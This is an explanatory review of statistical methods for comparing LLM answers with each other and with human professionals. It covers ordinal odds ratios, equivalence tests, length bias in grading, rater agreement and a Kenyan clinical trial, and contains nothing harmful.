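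The intercept's variance is 1.73, which is enough to check the two figures against each other with the earlier conversion from conditional to marginal ratios. The log of 51.8 is 3.95. Dividing it by √(1 + 0.346 × 1.73), or 1.26, gives 3.12, which is an odds ratio of about 23. The other systems fit just as well:

| System, against the Consensus search product | Mixed model | Converted to a marginal ratio | Ordinary regression |
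|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Advanced | 5.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.5 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4 | 35.4 | 16.8 | 15.2 |
| GPT-4o | 51.8 | 22.7 | 21.3 |

Nearly all of the increase comes from the change in what the ratio compares, so the mixed model did not reveal a larger advantage that the simpler analysis had missed.

Neither figure is precise. The 95% interval for 51.8 runs from 12.4 to 215.9, and resampling whole questions gives 17.9 to 338.8. The second upper limit is probably high partly because the Consensus product gave only one excellent answer, and about 36% of resamples leave out that question.

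Alalman and colleagues also tried a binary mixed regression on whether an answer was rated good or better. It was uninformative because GPT-4o and GPT-4 each had 25 out of 26 answers rated that highly. The ordinal regression could still use the difference between good and excellent.

### Fifty-two times the odds, or about one grade

The same comparison looks far less dramatic in means. GPT-4o averaged 3.69 and the Consensus product 2.54, a gap of 1.15 grades. The percentages fall somewhere in between:

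| Summary | GPT-4o | Consensus search product |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 73% | 4% |
| Good or better | 96% | 58% |
| Poor | 0% | 8% |

A random GPT-4o answer gets a higher grade than a random answer from the Consensus product with probability 0.89, counting ties as half.

Readers who take "fifty-two times the odds" to mean "fifty-two times as likely" or "fifty-two times as good" will overestimate the gap. But "1.15 points higher" makes the gap seem too small, because the scale has only four levels, and one system's typical answer is excellent while the other's needs at least minor correction. Odds ratios grow especially fast near the top of a scale. If 17% of GPT-4o's answers moved from good to excellent, raising its share of excellent answers from 73% to 90%, the odds of an excellent answer would more than triple while the mean rose by only 0.17.

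### GPT-4o and GPT-4: no difference found, and equivalence claimed

In the mixed model, the estimated odds of a better grade are 1.47 times as high for GPT-4o as for GPT-4, with an interval from 0.23 to 9.21 after a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons. Without the correction, the interval would run from about 0.4 to 5.3. Both intervals are too wide to tell whether one system is much better than the other.

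To support a claim that two systems are about equally good, researchers need an equivalence test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the most common version, called two one-sided tests:

1. Choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, in each direction.
2. Test whether the data rule out a difference at or beyond the upper limit.
3. Test whether they rule out one at or beyond the lower limit.
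4. Conclude that the two are equivalent only if both tests succeed.

With a 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin, as *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) points out. A comparison can fail both this test and the ordinary test for a difference, in which case the data are inconclusive. It can also pass both, if a large study detects a difference too small to matter.

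Alalman and colleagues applied the method to mean grades, with a margin of half a grade in either direction. GPT-4o's mean was 0.08 higher, with a 90% interval from −0.11 to 0.26, so the two systems met the criterion for equivalence.

This is consistent with the wide interval for the odds ratio. GPT-4o and GPT-4 got the same grade on 18 of the 26 questions. GPT-4o did better on five and GPT-4 on three, and the published intervals match what we would get if each of those eight differences was a single grade. The 18 ties are strong evidence that the difference in mean grade is small. The odds ratio depends mainly on how the other eight questions split, and a five-to-three split is compatible with true odds from about 0.3 to 11.

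Near the top of the scale, a large odds ratio can also correspond to a small difference in means. The upper end of an uncorrected 90% interval for the odds ratio is about 4.3. Converted to a marginal ratio, that would raise GPT-4's share of excellent answers from 65% to about 86%, but its mean only from 3.62 to about 3.85. This 0.23 increase is close to the upper limit of 0.26 from the analysis of means. The two analyses therefore allow about the same advantage, and the disagreement is over whether an advantage of that size is negligible.

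Half a grade seems a generous margin. It would allow one system to score a grade lower than another on every second answer, or to score poor instead of excellent on one answer in six. GPT-4o leads GPT-4o mini by 0.42 points, which is within the margin, yet the study reports this as a significant advantage (p = 0.034).

The researchers also set the margin while revising the paper, when they already had the grades. Drug regulators expect researchers to set the margin first. EMA (2005), guidance from the European Medicines Agency, describes a non-inferiority trial as showing that a product is not worse than its comparator by more than a small amount specified in advance. The agency's draft replacement, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), was open for comment until May 2026. Lakens also recommends setting the margin in advance in psychology, and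 Tomek and colleagues ask researchers to justify their margin.

The late choice of margin probably didn't decide the result for accuracy, since any margin above about 0.27 would have led to the same conclusion. It may have decided the result for comprehensiveness. GPT-4o's mean comprehensiveness rating was 0.23 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.03 to 0.49, so a margin of 0.45 would have reversed the conclusion.

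A stricter margin needs more questions. If the two systems were truly equal in accuracy and their grades differed as often as they did here, Lakens's approximate formula gives these numbers for an 80% chance of showing it:

| Margin for the difference in means | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 43 |
| 0.1 | 269 |

It would take roughly 3,000 questions to show that the odds ratio lies between 0.84 and 1.20, the range that Dubois and colleagues suggest treating as negligible. A compromise is to test equivalence on the concordance probability, which doesn't assume equal steps between grades. This probability is 0.54 for GPT-4o against GPT-4. The free online calculator by Tomek and colleagues includes such a test.

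### One panel, one run and no poor answers

The surgeons' separate grades are lost, but a companion study suggests how well such a panel agrees. *Assessing LLMs on IDSA Practice Guidelines for the Diagnosis and Treatment* (Milicevic, Ghandour and colleagues, 2025) was done in the same department over the same months. Three surgeons used nearly identical scales to grade answers to 13 questions about spinal infection from four of the five products, all except GPT-4. The study kept their individual grades, and Fleiss' kappa for accuracy was 0.61. The hip panel may have agreed about as well, but the surgeons and the answers were not the same.

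The companion study also shows how much a ranking depends on the questions. Gemini, fourth of five on hips, had the highest mean on spinal infection:

| Spinal infection, 39 grades each | Moderate | Good | Excellent | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Advanced | 1 | 18 | 20 | 3.49 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 13 | 21 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 23 | 14 | 3.31 |

GPT-4o is slightly ahead on excellent grades, while Gemini is clearly ahead on grades of good or better, so which one leads depends on the cutoff. The Consensus product came last again. Its published mean is 2.87, although its published counts give 3.03. Both figures are lower than GPT-4o mini's 3.31, but Alalman and colleagues say this study found the Consensus product better than GPT-4o mini.

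Each system answered each hip question once. To see how stable the ranking was, the researchers resampled the 26 questions 10,000 times. The Consensus product came last in more than 99% of the resamples, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 took the top two places in 99%. The order of those two was much less certain: GPT-4o came first in 76%. GPT-4o mini ranked above Gemini in 84%.

This resampling treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool, which fits poorly here because they cover every recommendation in five of the guideline's six parts. For someone interested only in those recommendations, the main uncertainty is how much the systems' answers would change if they were asked again, and a single run can't measure that separately.

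None of the three OpenAI systems gave a poor answer. With 26 answers each, the exact 95% interval for a system's true rate of poor answers runs from 0% to 13.2%. If the true rate were 13.2%, the chance of seeing no poor answers in 26 would be 0.868²⁶, or 2.5%. The Consensus product gave two poor answers, and its interval runs from 0.9% to 25.1%. The intervals overlap so much that the study can't show which system is less likely to give a dangerous answer. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take 367 answers with no poor ones.

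### Length: bias, substance or both

Longer answers got much better grades. On the same question, the odds of a higher accuracy grade were 16 times as high for each doubling of an answer's length (95% interval 6.8 to 38.7). After adjusting for which system wrote the answer, the ratio was 10.3. Average answer length ranged from 32 words for the Consensus product to 78 for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's answers were about 2.4 times as long as the Consensus product's, or 1.26 doublings. If surgeons reward length for its own sake, with an odds ratio of 10.3 per doubling, then by rough arithmetic length would account for a factor of about 19 in the odds ratio of 51.8, leaving 2.7 for everything else. If longer answers instead earned their grades by including more of what the guideline recommends, the whole 51.8 would reflect real quality.

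Longer answers tended to get higher grades, which could be because length biased the grades or because extra content made answers both longer and better. Adjusting for length can't distinguish between these explanations, because the regression uses only the association between length and grades, which both predict. The adjustment removes the bias if length is a source of it, but removes part of the quality that the surgeons were supposed to grade if extra content made the answers better.

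*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies such an adjustment to a test in which a language model chooses between a system's answer and a baseline answer. It fits a logistic regression with terms for the system, the difference in length and the instruction, then sets the length term to zero. The result estimates how often the language model would choose the system's answers if they were as long as the baseline's.

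*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) gives an example where this correction seems to go too far. People preferred deliberately concise answers to the baseline 11% of the time. The automatic evaluation put the figure at 16% without length control and 35% with it. The short answers presumably lacked content that people wanted, and the correction offset the penalty for omitting it.

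Adjusting for length also requires answers of similar length from every system. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) makes this point about the AlpacaEval method, which doesn't check the condition. In the hip study, the Consensus product's answers ran from 16 to 58 words and GPT-4o's from 35 to 118. Half of the Consensus product's answers were shorter than GPT-4o's shortest, and about three quarters of GPT-4o's were longer than the Consensus product's longest. A comparison at equal length would depend on a few answers and on the assumed shape of the relationship between length and rating.

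Experiments that change the length are more informative. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that length alone can sway readers, although expert graders with a reference answer may be harder to sway.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had lawyers compare legal documents that a language model had written under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. The better version was almost always longer. For 300 pairs that the lawyers had already judged, the researchers kept the excellent document and replaced the weaker one with a new version that was longer than the excellent document by about as much as the old one had been shorter. The same lawyers preferred the excellent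 document 70.3% of the time before the change and 43.7% of the time after it.

If length helped the excellent document before as much as it hurt it afterwards, and nothing else changed, then length explains the whole 26.7-point drop. Half of the drop, 13.3 points, is what length had added to the document's original lead. That is about two thirds of the lead, which was 20.3 points over an even split. This doesn't isolate a bias, because a language model asked for a much longer document may also add useful analysis. Yang and colleagues say that their estimate can't separate length from substance.

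Length doesn't guarantee a good grade. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the chatbot's answers had a median of 186 words and the physicians' 77, yet the physicians did better. GPT-4 nearly matched GPT-4o on the hip questions with 20% fewer words. The guideline's recommendations average 28 words, so an answer as short as the Consensus product's could have been complete. Alalman and colleagues say that its short answers left out information, which suggests that longer answers got better grades at least partly because they had more substance. To measure the effect of length alone, surgeons could grade two versions of the same answer, one padded with sentences that add no information.

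## Comparisons of language models with human professionals

Answers from people and systems often differ in length even more than the answers in the hip study did. People may also have less time than a system needs, or different instructions, so a gap in grades can partly reflect these conditions.

### Kenyan doctors and five systems

In the study by Mwaniki and colleagues, 145 Kenyan nurses wrote 7,606 vignettes, which are short case descriptions, based on situations they meet at work. Fifty-one doctors then answered them by hand in workshops, typically in 10 to 15 minutes each. All the doctors were medical graduates, and more than half had under a year of experience. The researchers removed unsuitable vignettes and 231 poor or incomplete answers, which left 5,107 vignettes. They drew 507 of these from twelve areas of nursing, such as child health and palliative care, and later dropped 15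 of the doctors' answers that did not fit the question. They report no such filter for the language models' answers, so the selection probably helped the doctors.

Five systems answered the same 507 vignettes in July and August 2025: GPT-4.1 and o3 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash and MedGemma from Google, and DeepSeek-R1. Six family physicians, working in pairs, graded the answers on eleven five-level scales without being told who had written them. If two grades were one level apart, the physicians used the lower one. They discussed larger gaps and brought in a third colleague if they still disagreed. The process produced about 33,000 consensus grades for some 3,000 answers.

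A 5 is the best grade on every scale, so a high grade for omissions means that little was missing. These are the averages for ten of the scales:

| Scale | Doctors | Systems, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of critical information | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Logical coherence | 2.96 | 4.30–4.73 |
| Understanding of the question | 2.99 | 4.32–4.74 |
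| Severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Clarity | 3.95 | 4.65–4.80 |
| Unnecessary information | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| Demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

On the eleventh scale, attention to local circumstances, the doctors averaged 4.33 and o3, the best system, 4.86.

Mwaniki and colleagues fitted a Bayesian cumulative mixed model with a separate effect for each source on each scale. They estimated that a doctor's answer had an 11% chance of earning a 4 or 5 for omissions, while every system's chance was above 90%, an odds ratio of at least 73. The doctors' chance was also below 50% on several other scales, including expert knowledge and severity of harm. The systems' credible intervals mostly overlapped, though o3 was usually slightly ahead.

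### Chance, strictness and disagreement

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. The doctors' grades for omissions had a standard deviation of 0.87, so the standard error of their mean over 492 answers is about 0.04. Answers by the same doctor are probably similar, and the paper describes no model term to account for that, but even a standard error three times as large would be far smaller than the 1.6-point gap.

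The rule for settling differences between the physicians' grades cannot explain the gap between the doctors and the systems either. Even if the physicians always differed by one level on the doctors' answers and never on the systems' answers, averaging their grades would only reduce the gap in omission scores between the doctors and the lowest system from 1.58 to 1.08 points. The rule matters more for ranking the systems, because their averages differ by about half a point or less on each scale in the table.

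Agreement between the paired physicians was low, with weighted kappas, one for each source on each scale, from −0.10 to 0.55. Many of the systems' grades are near the top of the scale, which can lower kappa even when raters rarely differ. Each kappa also covers answers from only one source, so o3's kappas measure whether two physicians agree about which of its answers are better, not whether they agree that o3 did better than the doctors.

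In an invented example, two equally strict raters grade equal numbers of answers from doctors and one system. Within each group, the grades have a standard deviation of 0.7 and a weighted kappa of 0.2, and the groups' averages differ by 1.6 points. Pooling the groups raises kappa to 0.65, because both raters grade most of the system's answers above most of the doctors'. The low kappas in the Kenyan study are therefore a good reason to distrust the grade of any single answer, but a much weaker reason to doubt the overall gap. They also can't reveal a bias that all six physicians share, such as a preference for thorough answers.

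The article and the notes to Mwaniki and colleagues' published code describe random intercepts for the panel in the regression, but neither mentions a term for the vignette. This probably does little harm, since each source has one consensus grade per vignette on each scale, so no answer counts more than once in a comparison on one scale. Ignoring the shared vignettes most likely makes the intervals for differences between sources wider than necessary. The panel term is a bigger limitation because it adjusts for a pair of physicians who grade everyone strictly, but not for a pair who are strict with doctors in particular.

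It is also unclear from the article and the notes whether all eleven scales share one set of thresholds. If they do, the regression assumes that grades for omissions and grades for demographic bias are spaced in the same way, and a poor fit on one scale could distort that scale's estimated percentages. The 11% at least looks plausible, since a normal distribution with the doctors' mean and standard deviation, rounded to whole grades, would put about 15% of their answers at 4 or above.

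### Different instructions and different lengths

The doctors were told to answer as if advising a front-line nurse, summarise the case briefly, give up to three possible diagnoses where appropriate, and recommend tests and treatment. They did not see the grading scales. The systems were prompted to act as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya, tailor their guidance to a community nurse there, and use local guidelines where appropriate. Two of the eleven scales cover agreement with guidelines and attention to local circumstances, so the prompt encouraged qualities that the physicians would grade.

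The doctors wrote a median of 100 words, while the systems' medians ranged from 377 words for DeepSeek-R1 to 1,015 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A person writing by hand for 15 minutes has little time to list every precaution and may leave out what a trained nurse already knows. The physicians who graded the answers may still have counted this as an omission.

Mwaniki and colleagues accept that length may have helped the systems on completeness, but say the longer answers did not contain noticeably more irrelevant material. The grades for unnecessary information support this claim. Even relevant information can be more than a busy reader wants, though. At 240 words a minute, a nurse would need about four minutes to read a typical Gemini answer and under half a minute to read a doctor's. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge the extra reading time and suggest that nurses would consult a system mainly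 about difficult cases, where the detail might be worth it.

They also say they never meant the two tasks to be equivalent. They describe the doctors as giving practical advice to a colleague, and the systems as producing the best medical reasoning they could. They warn that higher grades are not evidence of better performance in a clinic, and that a doctor may have received a low grade for sensibly allowing for scarce resources. They also note that each case was limited to a single exchange, with no chance to question the nurse or examine the patient, and that the study used only English.

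Given those limits, the study is good evidence that the systems' answers contained more of what experienced family physicians look for in a written answer, but poor evidence about how much the doctors knew. Giving both sides the same instructions and word limit would make the comparison more informative on that point.

### Recognising the author

Differences in length and structure also undermine blinding. When one source writes 100 words and the others write several hundred, raters can often tell them apart without labels. Mwaniki and colleagues concede that some raters may have guessed who wrote which answer.

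Asking a model to be brief doesn't prevent raters from recognizing its answers. Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, had three senior cancer specialists and a medical version of Llama 3 answer 50 questions that arose in European radiotherapy departments. The prompt asked the model for a very brief answer, while the specialists could write as much as they liked. The model's answers had a median length of 36 words, compared with 17 for the specialists' answers. Raters correctly identified 78% of the specialists' answers and 72% of the model's.

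The specialists averaged 3.63 out of 5 for quality and the system 3.38, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Dennstädt and colleagues tested an older system against much more experienced people than the Kenyan study did, so comparing the studies can't show whether the Kenyan gap would vanish if the systems wrote less.

Researchers who can't prevent raters from guessing an answer's source can record the guesses, as in the retina study. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a study of diabetes advice, three raters gave each answer six quality grades and a safety rating, and guessed its source. The analysts then compared grades by guessed source, regardless of the true source, and refitted their mixed models with word count as an extra term.

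### Therapists and three systems

*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) used 90 questions from a public website where licensed therapists answer questions about mental health. It paired one therapist's answer to each question with an answer from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama, with 30 questions per system. The systems received the question with no further instructions.

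In the survey, 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists each read both answers to three questions, in random order. They rated their agreement with statements such as "This response is clear" and "Overall, I like this answer" on a five-level scale. The members of the public graded all three systems' answers higher than the therapists' answers on all five statements, with every p-value below 0.0000001. The 23 therapists who took the survey also tended to grade the systems higher, even on whether an answer was professionally acceptable. The results from this smaller group are less certain, and most would not remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

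The answers again differed greatly in length. The reported effect size implies that a randomly chosen ChatGPT answer was longer than a randomly chosen therapist answer about 98% of the time. The therapists' answers also came from a public forum, and Wang and colleagues point out that answers there vary in depth and may fall short of professional standards.

The survey did not mention AI until participants had finished grading. They then correctly identified the source of both answers to a question about 45% to 60% of the time, compared with 16% by guessing. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between recognising the sources and the grades given, and conclude that the two were largely independent. Their regression gives an odds ratio of 0.80 for people who could tell the answers apart, and its standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.54 to 1.19, which is compatible with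 either no link or a sizeable one.

### The trouble with subtracting grades

To compare the three systems, Wang and colleagues subtracted the therapist's grade from the system's, which gives a number from −4 to 4. They fitted a cumulative mixed model to these differences:

log(P(difference at most k) / P(difference above k)) = threshold k − (system + background + participant)

Background stands for age, education, experience of therapy and similar terms, and each participant has a random intercept. The paper reports an odds ratio of about 0.31 for Gemini against ChatGPT (95% interval about 0.15 to 0.66, calculated from the standard error). This ratio compares the odds of a larger lead over the therapist, not of a better grade.

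The figure of 0.31 also applies only to the reference group, the 29% of participants who had never had therapy, because the regression lets the effect of the system vary with experience of therapy. The standard error of 0.38 is about what Whitehead's formula gives for 44 people, the size of that group, each comparing one answer from each system. For people with less than a year of therapy, the coefficients combine to give an odds ratio of 1.8 in Gemini's favour. The paper nevertheless presents 0.31 as a general result.

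A cumulative regression normally avoids assuming equal steps between grades, but subtracting one grade from the other before fitting it reintroduces that assumption, as in the signed-rank test. A two-grade lead always counts as larger than a one-grade lead, wherever on the scale each falls. Ties at 1 and at 5 both become 0, so the difference doesn't show whether both answers were bad or both were excellent.

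The top of the scale can also distort comparisons between systems. Suppose Gemini and ChatGPT both always earn a 5, but the therapists' answers always earn a 4 on Gemini's questions and a 3 on ChatGPT's. Gemini's lead is then always 1 and ChatGPT's always 2, so the regression would rank ChatGPT far ahead even though the two systems' grades are identical. A smaller distortion of this kind could have occurred in this study, because each system answered a different set of 30 questions and the regression has no term for the question.

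The missing term also makes the result look somewhat more certain than it is. The 44 people in the reference group shared 30 questions for each system, so some of them judged the same question. If their differences for the same question had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be about 1.2 times as large, and the p-value for Gemini against ChatGPT would rise from 0.002 to about 0.01.

Modelling the two grades directly avoids subtraction. Each pair of answers becomes two rows, one for the therapist's grade and one for the system's, and the regression is

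log(P(grade at most k) / P(grade above k)) = threshold k − (source + participant + question + answer)

The source term is zero for therapists and has its own value for each system. The participant term adjusts for how strictly each person grades, which is the main reason for subtracting ratings. A random slope can account for some people liking the systems' answers more than others do. The result is an ordinary odds ratio for a better grade, and the thresholds between grades can be any distance apart.

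### The average person and the best one

Outside medicine, the naming study by Madsen and colleagues kept every individual grade and reported an ordinal odds ratio of 2.38 in favour of the language model. The nine people who wrote the human names saw only a list of words for each concept, while the process that produced the language model's names began with the documents those words came from. Raters judged how well each name fitted the word list, so the extra material may not have been an advantage.

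The odds ratio compares the language model's name with a typical human name, although raters saw two human names for each concept. The language model's name beats a single human name 62% of the time. But if the scores follow bell curves with equal spreads, a team that collected two human names and picked the better one would beat the language model about 54% of the time.

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports a similar pattern for feedback on students' work. Every teaching assistant sometimes gave better feedback than the language model, including one whose average grade for feedback was much lower. Those who wrote longer feedback on average also tended to get higher average grades for it (correlation 0.50), but with so few feedback writers, this could be chance (p = 0.14).

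### Better notes, but no clear change in patients' health

People can grade a system's answers highly without wanting to rely on it. In the therapist study, 76% of participants from the public said they would rather seek help from a human therapist. Only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend a chatbot even for general information about mental health. Wang and colleagues add that an answer with low grades may still help a patient more than one with higher grades.

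A randomised trial in Kenya measured both grades and outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after three years of training, to work with or without advice from GPT-4o. The system read the notes as the officers typed them and flagged possible problems. A panel of six family physicians graded 2,000 of the resulting records on five levels, and a mixed model with proportional odds gave these results:

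| Statement about the record | Odds ratio for a better grade with the system | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis was appropriate | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| The notes were comprehensive | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| The treatment plan was appropriate | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering a serious error. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose officers had the system and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose officers did not. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the system's favour (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients with the system and 401 without, and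 another had 90 with it and 585 without.

This result is compatible with a modest benefit from the system. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. They estimated about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more. Grades clearly improved without a clear improvement in health. Patients were also no more satisfied, with an odds ratio of 1.02.

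The benefit could have been lost in two ways. The officers could copy the system's suggestions into their notes, so the physicians may partly have been grading the system's text rather than the patient's care. The officers also often didn't fully follow good advice. For 1,000 serious alerts, the panel rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel considered 72% of their decisions unjustified.

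An earlier review of such a system, *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support*, covered 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics. The system's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%, though some of those notes may have needed no change. Even advice that a clinician follows can help only if the patient can afford the treatment and takes it, and many patients recover or get worse regardless of the advice.

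Trials that measure health directly are hard to run. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial could need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions, over ten times as many as they enrolled.
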